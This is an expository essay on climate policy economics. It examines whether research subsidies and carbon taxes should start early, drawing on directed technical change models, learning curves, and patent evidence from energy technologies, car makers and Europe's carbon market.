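The low carbon tax also depends on the simulated climate recovering quickly. With ε at 10, the temperature returns to its preindustrial level after about 90 years, whereas Goulder expects carbon dioxide concentrations to take centuries to fall even without further emissions. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that carbon leaves the atmosphere more slowly than in their equation and that a real carbon tax would have to last longer. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change: Comment*, Hourcade,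 Pottier and Espagne (2012) call the model's values for carbon sinks and the elasticity of substitution unrealistic, and report that more realistic values lead to very different results. They also argue that Acemoglu and colleagues' own numbers do not support the claim that strict climate policy reduces long-run growth little, if at all.

### The dispute over patent length

Patents in the model last one period, which is five years in the simulations. The legal term in the United States is 20 years, and models of economic growth usually let patents last forever. Greaker and Heggedal (2012), in *A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change*, objected that the one-period assumption drives the result about research subsidies.

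Patent length matters because it affects whether an inventor can profit from future carbon taxes. If a carbon tax is low today but will be high in fifteen years, an inventor whose battery patent would expire in five years gains nothing from the later tax and may choose to work on petrol engines. With a longer patent, the same inventor would profit from the high tax and might choose batteries now. On this view, a government that commits to a rising carbon tax has already given scientists a reason to switch to clean research. Greaker and Heggedal add that the standard role of a carbon tax is to correct present and future environmental harm, and that a research subsidy should only correct failures in the market for knowledge.

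When patents in the model last until somebody invents a better version of the machine, and the other parameters stay the same, the results change. With ε at 10 and a discount rate of 1.5%, the best carbon tax makes clean research more profitable in every period without a research subsidy. The tax is also the same as in the combined policy, so the multiple of 40 found with short patents disappears. With ε at 3, clean technology starts much further behind, and a temporary research subsidy is still necessary.

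Greaker and Heggedal thought the high elasticity more realistic because clean technologies such as electric cars provide nearly the same service as the ones they replace. But the estimates of 2 to 3 for energy as a whole are closer to the elasticity in their other simulation, where they found that a subsidy is needed. Their objection refutes the claim that a carbon tax alone must be enormous, but not the case for a subsidy.

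Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated the objection in a footnote, answering that even a perfectly enforced patent that never expires does not pay inventors for what others later build on their work. Suppose an inventor improves a solar panel from 100 units of output to 110, and over the next 35 years other people double its output. The panel then produces 220 units instead of 200, so the original improvement is now worth 20 units. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous consider an extreme system in which later inventors must compensate earlier ones for the profit they take away, but even then the patent pays the first inventor only for the original 10 units.

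This would not change the direction of research if it affected clean and dirty inventors equally. But in a move to clean energy, nobody will build on the last improvement to gas turbines, so clean inventors bear the shortfall.

Clean inventors are also more likely to have their patents overtaken by a better version. In Greaker and Heggedal's simulations, a patent has a 9.6% chance of being overtaken every five years in the sector where all the scientists work, and no chance in the sector they have left. An inventor whose patent is overtaken loses all income from it, although society keeps the benefit of the improvement.

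Two of the objectors later supported the subsidy. In *Environmental Policy and the Direction of Technical Change*, Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl (2018) let future carbon taxes influence today's research, as in the 2012 comment, and added decreasing returns, so that each extra scientist in a field achieves less than the last. They concluded that governments should give priority to clean research. When most researchers work on clean technology, clean inventions have larger spillovers to later inventors and a higher risk of being overtaken, so the gap between an invention's value to society and its earnings is wider for clean inventions than for dirty ones.

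This defence relies on each invention improving an existing machine. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous point out that if inventions were separate new products that later inventors did not build on, and if patents were permanent, the best policy might be a carbon tax with no research subsidy.

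## What waiting costs in the model, and which early action it supports

The economy grows slowly while clean technology catches up. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this slowdown as the number of periods the economy needs, after the switch, to reach the output it would have reached in one period without the switch. Delay widens the technology gap, which increases that number.

### A delay of 35 years

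If research is equally productive in both sectors, the measure is:

T = ln(1 + ((1 + g)^k − 1) × G^k) / (k × ln(1 + g)), rounded up to a whole number

Here g is the yearly progress of whichever sector has the scientists, G is the technology gap, and k is (1 − α)(ε − 1), the same exponent that set the relative profit of dirty research. If α is one third and ε is 3, k is 4/3.

Suppose g is 2% and dirty machines are twice as productive as clean ones. The dirty input then earns about 2.5 times as much revenue as the clean input, so the clean input earns 28% of the total. Making clean machines 2% better raises the economy's output by about 0.6%, while the same improvement in dirty machines would raise it by 1.4%. It therefore takes about two and a half years of clean research to match one year of dirty research, which the formula rounds up to 3.

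If the government waits 35 years, the gap doubles from 2 to 4:

| | Start now | Start after 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research subsidy needed at the start | 154% | 539% |
| Years until the subsidy can end | 36 | 71 |
| Years of clean research to match one year of normal growth | 3 | 6 |

Each year of delay adds about one year of catch-up, because clean technology closes the gap at 2% a year, the same rate at which dirty technology widened it. If clean research advanced by only 1% a year, each year of delay would add about two years of catch-up. The finishing date moves back by more than the added catch-up because the catch-up also starts later. A government that starts now can end its subsidy in 36 years, while the one that waits can end it in 106.

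The measure T covers only the first year's worth of lost growth, so the next table follows both economies for longer. It sets output and the use of dirty input at 100 in the first year, and assumes that neither government taxes carbon and that warming does not reduce output.

| Year | Output, switch now | Output, switch in year 35 | Dirty input, switch now | Dirty input, switch in year 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
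| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 131 | 174 | 76 | 230 |
| 70 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| 105 | 347 | 262 | 29 | 153 |

The economy that waits is richer for the first 70 years. In year 70 the two economies are equally rich, but the one that waited burns four times as much fossil fuel. After that it stays poorer, because its clean technology is always 35 years behind the other's.

So the longer catch-up alone doesn't settle the case for starting early. In the simulations by Acemoglu and colleagues, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to people who are twice as rich. If we value the output in the table that way and still ignore climate damage, switching now is better than waiting 35 years at a discount rate of 0.1%, but worse at 1.5%. At the higher rate, we would also need to count climate damage to justify starting early.

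Delay also raises T more when clean and dirty inputs are closer substitutes. Acemoglu and colleagues show that T rises with ε and that a wider gap raises T more when ε is high. Buyers of close substitutes spend most of their money on the better one, so improving the worse one adds little to total output until it has nearly caught up. If the world uses six times as much dirty energy as clean, a ten-year delay raises T (before rounding) from 3.2 to 4.1 years when ε is 3, and from 4.1 to 9.5 years when ε is 10.

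All of this slow growth arises because the model assumes a fixed number of scientists, so every scientist who joins the clean sector leaves the dirty one. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous caution that this is "not an innocuous assumption". If governments could train more scientists, clean research could grow without as large a loss elsewhere.

### The welfare cost of delay

To put a value on delay, Acemoglu and colleagues kept the clean research subsidy and the carbon tax at zero for ten, twenty or thirty years, and then let the government adopt the best policy available from that point. They express the loss as a percentage of consumption in every period, compared with adopting the best policy at once:

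| Delay | ε = 10, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 10, discount rate 1.5% | ε = 3, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

The 8.5% loss from a ten-year delay is like giving up about one month's consumption every year, forever. It is so large because the delayed economy's clean technology stays ten years behind permanently, and losing ten years of progress at 2% a year lowers long-run output by about 18%. A discount rate of 0.1% gives that distant loss nearly full weight. The dirty research done during the delay makes up for little of it, because an economy that runs on clean inputs has hardly any use for better coal plants.

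At a discount rate of 1.5%, the same ten-year delay costs 0.69%. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that with a high enough elasticity, the discount rate has little effect on the best policy. This holds in their simulations with ε at 10, where all research switches to the clean sector immediately at either rate. But delay costs about twelve times more at the lower rate, so the old dispute over discounting still matters for how urgent the switch is.

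With ε at 3, the best policy also depends on the discount rate. At 0.1%, it still moves all research to the clean sector immediately. At 1.5%, it moves research there only after about 50 years and uses a carbon tax in the meantime, which keeps rising for over 185 years. Scientists would therefore stay in the dirty sector throughout a thirty-year delay even under the best policy, so the 0.20% loss in that column comes from the missing carbon tax.

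This exception matters because estimates of the elasticity for energy as a whole (2 to 3) are much closer to 3 than to 10, although Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report two studies with values above 3 for electricity. In the simulations closest to most of the evidence, the model's optimal policy is to start clean research immediately if society is patient and to wait fifty years if it is less patient.

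The fifty-year wait carries a large risk, however. In that simulation, the temperature rises for about 300 years and peaks fairly close to the 6°C that the model treats as a disaster. The planner can let the temperature get that close because the model has no uncertainty and the planner knows exactly where the limit is. A real government doesn't know where the limit is, and Acemoglu and colleagues list environmental risk among the things that later work should add.

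At a discount rate of 1.5%, the choice of policies matters more than the starting date. With ε at 10, a government that did nothing for thirty years and then used both a carbon tax and a research subsidy would lose 0.79% of consumption, while one that began at once but used only a carbon tax would lose 1.66%. With ε at 3, the losses would be 0.20% for the delay and 3.15% for the tax alone. The model probably overstates the losses from a tax alone because it assumes short patents, which Greaker and Heggedal objected to.

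### Early research does not require equally early cuts

The welfare figures above cannot show whether emission cuts should start as early as clean research, because that experiment delays the research subsidy and the carbon tax together.

Besides discounting and better technology, Goulder gives a third reason to make most of the cuts later: replacing a power plant halfway through its life wastes much of what it cost. Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl (2007) mention another reason in *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy*. Natural processes gradually remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the world can emit somewhat more in total for a given concentration target if it emits early.

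Goulder and Mathai found that research shifts some emissions cuts into the future because it makes later cuts cheaper. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 today and would cost $40 in twenty years without government-funded research. If the government pays for research, the later cost falls to $30, which makes it more attractive to postpone that cut. The result supports spending on research early, because the research has to be done before the cheaper cuts become possible.

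Goulder reports that in their simulations with a fixed concentration target, induced progress barely changed the timing of emissions cuts but had a much bigger effect on their cost. With a limit of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2200, it lowered the cost by about 30%. The saving was 51% with a strict limit of 350 and 7% with a loose limit of 838. When the amount of cuts was instead set by weighing their costs and benefits, the saving was only 2.3%.

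Another problem is that Goulder and Mathai's scenario with induced progress has all the progress of their other scenario and more, so future cuts are cheaper in it. Gerlagh and colleagues cite a criticism by Pade and Greaker that this difference in costs explains most of the result, and that extra progress from any other source would have had much the same effect. If so, the finding is mainly that cheaper future cuts are a reason to leave more cuts for the future, which is true but has little to do with research in particular.

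The best immediate cuts in these models are modest. In Goulder and Mathai's simulations, the best policy cuts emissions in the first year by about 0.8% to meet the fixed target, and by about 0.5% when costs are weighed against benefits. Goulder calls such amounts "not trivial", but they are much smaller than the immediate deep cuts proposed in the Stern Review.

The 2012 model has a similar pattern when ε is 3 and the discount rate is 0.1%. All scientists switch to clean research immediately, but clean inputs take more than a century to reach 90% of input production. In the worked example, 35 years of clean research without a carbon tax reduce dirty input use by only 24%. This literature therefore supports early action most strongly for research, while how fast to cut emissions depends more on how much harm they do.

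### When technology has to be used to get cheaper

The case for early cuts is stronger if costs fall through learning by doing. Economists usually describe this with an experience curve:

cost = C × (total units ever produced)^(−b)

The learning coefficient b sets how much each doubling of total production lowers the cost. If b is 0.32, each doubling lowers the cost by 20%, the figure that Manne and Richels assumed for electricity in a study that Goulder reviews. Their new technology starts at 9.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and needs two and a half doublings to reach 5.5 cents.

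Going from 100 wind turbines to 200 lowers the cost by the same percentage as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so early cost reductions take far fewer units. But the first buyers pay the highest price and everyone who buys later benefits, so too few people may want to go first. Waiting does not help, because on this view nothing gets cheaper until somebody buys it.

Using a new technology to cut emissions early therefore has an extra benefit. But learning, like research, also makes future cuts cheaper, which is why Goulder and Mathai got an ambiguous answer. Manne and Richels let electricity costs fall with experience, and the best policy in their model still had much larger cuts after 2030 than before. Cuts in the first ten years came to about 1% of global emissions.

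Even a large learning effect is a reason to buy particular young technologies, not to cut emissions in general. A carbon tax encourages the cheapest cuts first. A power company might respond by burning gas instead of coal, which lowers emissions but gives nobody experience with wind turbines.

Learning rates are also hard to measure. Nordhaus points out that costs can fall for many reasons besides experience, including research, larger factories and ideas from other industries. Sales usually grow over the same years, so a statistical comparison of cost with total production attributes the whole fall in cost to experience. Lower costs also raise sales, which strengthens the correlation further.

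In one of his examples, experience has no effect on costs. Outside progress lowers an industry's costs by 1% a year. Demand would grow by 4% a year at constant prices, and the falling price adds another 1%, so output grows by 5%. A comparison of the two trends shows costs falling by 1% for every 5% increase in total production. That gives a learning coefficient of 0.2, or a cost reduction of about 13% each time total production doubles, although the true coefficient is zero. If the true coefficient is 0.25, the same method gives 0.4.

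Nordhaus found that adding a separate time trend to the statistics, which should solve the problem, makes the estimates unstable. He estimated learning coefficients for 34 American industries with and without a trend. The two sets had a correlation of 0.009, so one was practically useless for predicting the other. Without the trend, only 4 of the 34 coefficients fell in the plausible range between 0 and 0.5.

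Such errors have large effects in models that choose between technologies. In a model with learning, each unit built today makes later units cheaper, and the model subtracts that benefit from the unit's cost. With a learning coefficient of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, this lowers the cost by 39% to 51%, depending on how fast output grows. If the learning is not real, the model will select a lot of a technology because it counts only about half the true cost.

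Some technologies have become more expensive with experience. A summary of a National Academies workshop cites nuclear reactors in the United States and France, and the Lockheed TriStar airliner.

These objections weaken the case for early purchases more than the case for early research. Research may have caused some of the cost reductions attributed to production in experience curves. If so, a government that relies on these curves will spend too much on buying equipment and too little on improving it. Nordhaus doesn't dispute that people learn from experience, but he argues that nobody has reliably measured how much.

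### What to do if research support is not available

The contrast between research and learning by doing depends partly on what the government can do. Goulder and Mathai assume a government that can get the right amount of research done and choose emission cuts separately. In practice, a government may have only a research subsidy that covers every industry, or no effective way to tell useful clean research from the rest.

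Gerlagh and colleagues studied a government that can set only an environmental tax. In their model, inventors sell to the makers of clean equipment, and patents last one period. A better solar panel therefore earns its inventor nothing unless people buy it before the patent expires. The government has to create early customers to get early research, so the technology is used while it is still expensive, as it would be under learning by doing. Under certain conditions, the best tax path is the same for research as for learning by doing.

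*Optimal timing of climate change policy* (2009), by the same three economists, concludes that a government should use direct support for climate research to step up innovation early. If it can't provide that support, it should set its carbon tax higher than the harm emissions cause for as long as the clean industry is developing. Without research support, then, the argument for early research also becomes an argument for early emission cuts. Longer patents would weaken that argument, for the reason Greaker and Heggedal gave.

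Announcing a policy early can achieve some of the same effect at lower cost. Goulder reports simulations of a tax of $25 a tonne in the United States, introduced either without warning or with ten years' notice. Early announcement reduced the total economic cost by about a third for the same reduction in emissions. In the simulations, firms making alternative energy increased their research as soon as the tax was announced, because hiring researchers and building equipment gradually is cheaper than doing it all at once. This only works if firms believe the announcement, and a government that promises a tax ten years ahead may not be in office when it takes effect.

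The right early action may also differ between technologies. Nobody can gain experience with commercial fusion plants before they exist, so early action on fusion has to mean research. The case for early purchases is stronger for solar cells, which people already install. Coppens et al. (2024) find that the best climate policy depends heavily on how a model represents technical change, whether the goal is to balance costs against benefits or to meet a fixed target at the lowest cost. A recommendation to act early based on a model of one kind of technical change may therefore not apply to a technology that improves in another way.

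## Evidence from patents that research changes direction and keeps to it

The case for early research rests on the claims that research follows profit and that new results build mainly on earlier results in the same field. Economists test these claims mostly with patents. Each patent has a date, an owner and a detailed technical classification, so economists can count a firm's inventions in batteries separately from those in petrol engines. Company accounts rarely split research spending that way.

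### American energy patents after the oil shocks

American inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972. They applied for 36 in 1973, the year of the first oil crisis, then 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, calls the speed of this increase perhaps the most striking finding of his work.

Popp's main study, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), compares energy prices with the share of all American patent applications that went to each of eleven energy technologies from 1970 to 1994. Popp used shares because the total number of applications rose and fell for reasons unrelated to energy. The long-run elasticity was 0.354, so if energy prices stay 10% higher, a technology with 2% of all applications eventually has about 2.07%. More than half of the increase comes within five years.

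Popp also tested whether earlier knowledge affects how much energy research inventors do. Each patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so he gave more weight to past patents that later inventors cited often. Inventors did more energy research when they had more useful knowledge to build on, which supports the second claim.

But newer energy patents attracted fewer citations than older ones, even after Popp allowed for the number of later patents that could have cited them. He took this as a sign of diminishing returns. Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp (2005), in *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To*, found diminishing returns both over time and within a single year. Diminishing returns work against lock-in, because researchers who have used up the best ideas in a field have a reason to leave it.

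The jump in patents may also overstate how fast new research began. In an early draft of the 2002 study, Popp (1999) found that new sources of energy responded to prices faster than ways of saving energy. He suspected that some of the first inventions after the crisis were existing ideas that became worth selling only when energy got expensive.

The larger weakness is that Popp had only one national price series. Aghion and colleagues point out that economy-wide shocks can move energy prices and innovation at the same time. A recession, for example, can lower both oil prices and research budgets, and a comparison over time will make it look as if the fall in prices caused the fall in research.

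### Car makers and fuel prices

Aghion and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year. Crude oil costs about the same everywhere, but fuel taxes differ between countries and change at different times. A car maker that sells mostly in Germany therefore faces different fuel prices from one that sells mostly in the United States.

They had no sales figures by country for small firms, so they looked at where each firm had taken out patents between 1965 and 1985. A firm pays for patent protection where it expects to sell. If it had 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices got a weight of two thirds and German prices one third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. The weights predate the study period, so later changes in a firm's research could not affect them.

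The study follows 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. Clean patents cover electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and dirty patents cover combustion engines. Aghion and colleagues counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, to leave out minor ones. This gave 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents since 1978. The average firm produced one clean patent every twelve years and one dirty patent every four or five years. The ten largest holders had 36% of the clean patents and 47% of the dirty ones.

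Aghion and colleagues found that a 10% higher fuel price goes with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty patents a year later. The estimates are similar with a lag of two or three years.

Aghion and colleagues used electricity prices to test whether fuel taxes themselves encourage clean research, or whether countries that worry about the climate tax fuel and also encourage clean research in other ways. Concern about the climate should push up electricity prices too, so if it explained the result, higher electricity prices should go with more clean patents. Instead, higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents. This is what one would expect if firms are thinking about their customers, since higher electricity prices make electric cars more expensive to run. The electricity estimate is less precise than the one for fuel.

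The size of the fuel price effect is less certain than its direction. When Aghion and colleagues started their analysis in 1991 instead of 1986, a 10% higher fuel price was still associated with about 8% more clean patents, but the fall in dirty patents shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant. Using one alternative method, they found no effect on clean patents in those years.

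Public research spending had no significant effect on clean patents. This seems to weaken the case for early action, because the 2012 model relies on a subsidy for clean research. But the spending figures covered energy-efficient transport in general, and most of the money went to efficiency. When Aghion and colleagues separated out grey innovation (research that makes a dirty technology pollute less per unit of use without replacing it), 10% more public spending was associated with 0.8% more grey patents. The spending may have increased the kind of research it funded, so the result is little evidence of what a large subsidy for electric cars alone would have done.

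### A firm's own history and its neighbours' research

To test for path dependence, Aghion and colleagues counted each firm's past clean and dirty patents separately, reducing each patent's weight by 20% a year. They did the same for other firms in the countries where that firm's inventors worked, because engineers learn from research done nearby.

| A 10% larger stock of | Change in the firm's clean patents | Change in its dirty patents |
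|---|---|---|
| Its own past clean patents | +3.1% | 0% |
| Its own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean patents | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' dirty patents | −1.7% | +1.5% |

Firms that have done a lot of clean research go on to do more of it, and the same is true of dirty research. Nearby research has a similar effect, so a firm whose inventors work among engine designers produces more engine patents and fewer clean ones.

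The second row shows that a firm that has done more engine research also patents more clean inventions. The 2012 model does not predict this, because in that model dirty research does nothing for clean technology. The effect on the firm's dirty patents is four times as large, so its research still tilts towards engines. If a firm's dirty stock doubles, these estimates imply about 47% more dirty patents and 10% more clean ones.

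The effect of past engine research on clean patenting seems to depend on the kind of research. When grey patents were counted separately, a 10% larger stock of them was associated with 1.9% more clean patents, while a larger stock of purely dirty patents made no difference. These estimates are less precise because the different stocks tend to rise and fall together. One possible explanation is that some grey research, such as work on electronic fuel injection, may teach a firm things it can use in a hybrid.

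### Does past research cause later research?

A firm may patent batteries year after year because it learns from each battery how to make the next one. Or its founders may have been battery chemists, and it would have patented batteries even without that learning. If such differences between firms are the whole explanation, a government that pays an engine maker to work on batteries for five years will get five years of battery research and little afterwards.

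The usual solution is to allow for each firm's permanent tendency to patent. This is difficult here, because a firm's average record already includes the effects of its past research. Aghion and colleagues tried three methods, which gave quite different elasticities:

| How the method estimates permanent differences | Past clean research on clean patents | Past dirty research on dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
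| Partly from the firm's later patents (main method) | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| From the firm's patents before 1986 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| From the firm's patents over the whole period | 0.43 | 0.65 |

(The main figures are slightly lower than those above because these regressions also include public research spending and emission rules.)

Aghion and colleagues suspect that the method using patents before 1986 does not remove all the permanent differences between firms. Clean patents were rare then, so early records are a poor guide to which firms would become good at clean research. If they are right, about half of the effect of past dirty research in that row comes from permanent differences between firms.

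The choice of method also affects how long a lead is estimated to last. Suppose the whole industry's stock of dirty patents is 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. Under the main method, firms' own stocks and their neighbours' stocks together raise new dirty patents by about 7%. Because this is less than 10%, the extra stock shrinks, and half of it is gone after about ten years. If past research had no influence on later research, half would be gone after about three years. The method that uses patents before 1986 gives a rise of about 13%, so the lead would keep growing.

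So in the more credible estimates, a lead lasts a long time and then fades. This effect is weaker than lock-in, but it is still a reason to start early, because ten years is a long time in climate policy.

Even the main method removes only fixed differences between firms. A firm that decides in 1995 to move into batteries and hires a team will have more battery patents in 1996 and more again in 1999, whether or not the earlier patents led to the later ones. The results for neighbours are less open to this objection, because a firm doesn't choose what other companies study. But firms in one country share universities and government programmes, which could push them all in the same direction.

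Citations are more direct evidence because they record what inventors built on. Aghion and colleagues report citation patterns consistent with knowledge passing much more within clean research and within dirty research than between the two. Together with Popp's results, this makes it likely that past research causes some of the persistence. It is hard to tell how much from patent records alone, because firms' research histories weren't randomly assigned.

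### When clean car research would catch up

Aghion and colleagues used their estimates to simulate patenting up to 2030 and find when the world's stock of clean car patents would overtake the stock of dirty ones. They treated that point as a rough sign that clean technology could compete without further help. They predicted each firm's patents for the next year from fuel prices and its existing stocks, added those patents to the stocks, and repeated the calculation. In 2005, firms produced 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, up from 10 in the 1980s.

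If fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, clean knowledge would overtake dirty knowledge only well after 2030. With a permanent 10% increase in 2006, this would still happen after 2030. Bringing the date forward to 2020 would take a 40% increase.

A 40% increase in fuel prices is large, though they rose by a similar amount in the 1990s. At a pump price of $1 a litre, the increase is 40 cents. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, so this equals a carbon tax of roughly $170 a tonne. Aghion and colleagues also considered whether such a tax would slow economic growth, since slower growth would hold back clean research more than dirty research. If the tax cut annual growth in income per person by a quarter of a percentage point, clean knowledge would catch up with dirty knowledge in 2022.

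They then repeated the simulation with all the stocks frozen at their 2005 levels, so that new research no longer led to more research. Without a price increase, the gap between clean and dirty knowledge was narrower than before, because the larger dirty stock had led to more dirty research in the earlier simulation. But the 40% price increase also had much less effect. Path dependence therefore makes a lead harder to overturn, but it also strengthens the effect of a policy that starts to overturn it.

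In the simulation, clean knowledge eventually catches up even at 2005 prices, because firms were still responding to earlier price rises and rising incomes favour clean research. This supports the claim that the market switches too late, as in the model where fossil fuel gradually runs short, but not the claim that it never switches.

Aghion and colleagues described these scenarios as a rough exploration, not a precise forecast. Neither scenario came about, because fuel prices neither stayed at their 2005 level nor rose once and then held steady.

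Electric cars have since grown from about 4% of new cars sold worldwide in 2020 to more than 20% in 2024, by the International Energy Agency's count, which includes plug-in hybrids. Many customers switched despite the combustion engine's century of accumulated research, once batteries got cheap and China, the United States and many European countries subsidised buyers and tightened emissions rules. This doesn't show that the simulation was too pessimistic, because it covered patents, not sales, and because governments did a lot more than tax fuel.

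Some of the knowledge also came from outside the car industry. Of the ten largest holders of clean car patents up to 2005, only the battery maker Samsung SDI held no engine patents. Makers of phones and laptops had been paying for better batteries for years, and an account of the car industry's own stocks of clean and dirty knowledge omits most of the resulting progress.

It is harder to say whether clean patents have overtaken dirty ones. Low-carbon technologies of all kinds rose from 2% to 4% of European patents within a few years of 2005. *The evolving boundary of green technology*, by Barbieri, Hötte and Persoon, describes conflicting accounts of the 2010s, with several studies reporting a slowdown in green patents and others reporting continued growth. The counting rule that Aghion and colleagues used would also miss any invention not patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United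 States. China buys most of the world's electric cars, and a Chinese firm that sells mainly at home has little reason to patent in all three places.

### Europe's carbon market

Fuel prices are only a stand-in for climate policy. The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, allows a more direct test. About 12,000 power stations and factories must hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade permits with each other.

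Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used the fact that the market covers only large plants. A glassworks, for example, is included if it can melt more than 20 tonnes a day. Two glass companies of the same size can therefore face different rules if one has a single large works and the other has several small ones.

Low-carbon patents by regulated firms rose by 125% between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009, compared with 65% for other firms. But the two groups were already very different. About one firm in 5,500 was regulated, yet these firms had filed one in twelve of the low-carbon patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre therefore matched 3,428 regulated firms with unregulated firms in the same country and industry that had similar sales and patent records.

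In this comparison, the carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by 36%. The extra patents amount to a 9% increase across all 5,568 regulated firms in the data, and to less than 1% of Europe's low-carbon patents. The market accounts for about 2% of the surge in low-carbon patenting after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked at 12,000 firms that probably sold technology to regulated companies or bought it from them, and found no convincing effect.

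The response among the firms it covered was large for a permit price that averaged about €10 a tonne and at times fell almost to zero. Popp's estimates imply that a price that low would raise energy patents by less than 2%. Firms may have been preparing for higher prices, since permits for later delivery cost more than permits for immediate use. They did not cut back their other research, and their patents for other technologies rose slightly.

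Most of the early emission cuts probably came from power companies running gas plants before coal plants, which requires no new technology. *Carbon Pricing and Cross Border Innovation Spillovers* cites reviews of the wider evidence by Lilliestam and colleagues in 2021 and 2022, which found few increases in innovation from carbon pricing, and rather weak ones at best. One possible reason is that a polluting firm can move its production to a country without a carbon price.

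Firms responded to prices in both the car study and the carbon market study. The studies differ in how much total research shifted, and the price is an obvious reason. At €10 a tonne, carbon adds about two cents to a litre of petrol, far less than the 40% increase in the simulation. The carbon market study is good evidence that having a carbon market does not by itself redirect research, but because permits were so cheap, it is weak evidence about what a high carbon tax would do.

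### What patents fail to measure

Most patents have little commercial value, yet each adds as much to a patent count as a breakthrough does. Firms also keep some inventions secret, so patent data omit them. Cars are a favourable case for patent studies. In a survey of American research laboratories, the car industry ranked among the top three for how well patents protect against imitation. The results may apply less well to industries that rely on secrecy.

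The number of patents can even fall while new inventions get better at cutting pollution, so a count can be misleading. Popp studied scrubbers, the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal plants. Before 1990, most new American coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of it. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but had no reason to make them remove more. A 1990 law replaced this requirement with tradable permits. The number of scrubber patents then fell, but the new inventions removed more sulphur dioxide, and in 1995 power companies installed eleven scrubbers that removed at least 95%.

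Patents also don't record what people do with better technology. Between 1980 and 2004, passenger cars became only 6.5% more fuel-efficient while their horsepower rose by 80%. Engineers had greatly improved engines, but most of the benefit went into making cars bigger and more powerful.

The definition of a green patent changes as well. Barbieri and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 editions of the same patent database for inventions filed between 1980 and 2016. New categories raised the number of green patents by about 9%, and better coverage of national patent offices raised it by about 10%. Batteries were among the fields that changed most. Common rules for excluding minor patents had a far larger effect, removing between 42% and 93% of the total and a disproportionate share of patents from Asian offices. Aghion and colleagues got similar results when they required patents in only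 Europe and the United States, so their choice of rule probably doesn't explain their findings for the years up to 2005, though it would matter more today.

Still, energy patents do correspond to real energy savings. Popp linked them to energy use in 13 American industries and found that the median patent saved $14.5 million of energy in the long run, while the industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. New inventions accounted for about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise, and the rest came from changes such as replacing energy with other inputs.

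Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, used product data instead of patents to study the efficiency of air conditioners and water heaters on sale in the United States. Between a quarter and a half of the improvement over two decades was associated with the rise in energy prices after 1973, and the response to prices became stronger once manufacturers had to label their products' energy use. Minimum efficiency standards also helped. But a sizeable part of the improvement seems to have been unrelated to prices or policy, as the older climate models assumed all of it was.

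## Poor substitutes, shared knowledge and scarce researchers as limits on the case

Patent records show that research follows prices and tends to stay in its field, but not how well clean energy can replace dirty energy. If clean energy is a poor substitute, moving researchers to clean technology achieves much less. The case for early action also weakens if clean researchers can easily build on fossil fuel research, or if every new clean researcher has to leave other useful work.

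### How easily clean energy replaces dirty energy

Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution from how the mix of clean and dirty energy changes when their relative price changes. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017), in *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, used industry data from 26 countries and found an elasticity significantly above 1. Jo (2025), in *Substitution Between Clean and Dirty Energy with Biased Technical Change*, studied French manufacturing firms. Sousa (2025), in *The Aggregate Green Elasticity of Substitution*, gives the 26-country estimates as 3 for businesses that use energy and 1.8 for power generation, and Jo's as 1.4 to 3, depending on the statistical method. Together these estimates run from 1.4 to 3, a wider range than the 2 to 3 that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report for the same research.

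The table shows what the 2012 model implies at these values, if the world uses six times as much dirty energy as clean and clean machines improve by 2% a year after the switch:

| ε | Dirty machines' lead in productivity | Profit from dirty research relative to clean | Years for clean machines to catch up | Change in dirty production each later time clean productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
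| 1.4 | 6.8 times | 1.7 times | 97 | +5% |
| 2 | 3.8 times | 2.4 times | 68 | −21% |
| 3 | 2.4 times | 3.3 times | 45 | −50% |

When clean and dirty energy are poorer substitutes, a smaller subsidy is enough to move scientists into clean research, but the government has to pay it for much longer and gets less for it. At an elasticity of substitution of 1.4, clean technology takes almost a century to catch up, and fossil fuel use still rises afterwards, so the government also needs a permanent carbon tax.

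Sousa's own estimate of the elasticity of substitution for the whole United States economy is only 0.50, which would make clean and dirty energy complements. Sousa compared states from 1990 to 2022, relying on differences in their energy mixes that make some more affected than others when world fuel prices rise. Earlier studies had left out private cars and homes. Transport accounts for over 53% of American energy spending, and more than 99% of that goes to fossil fuels. If 0.50 is the right number for the 2012 model, research subsidies cannot prevent disaster, and growth has to stop to avoid it.

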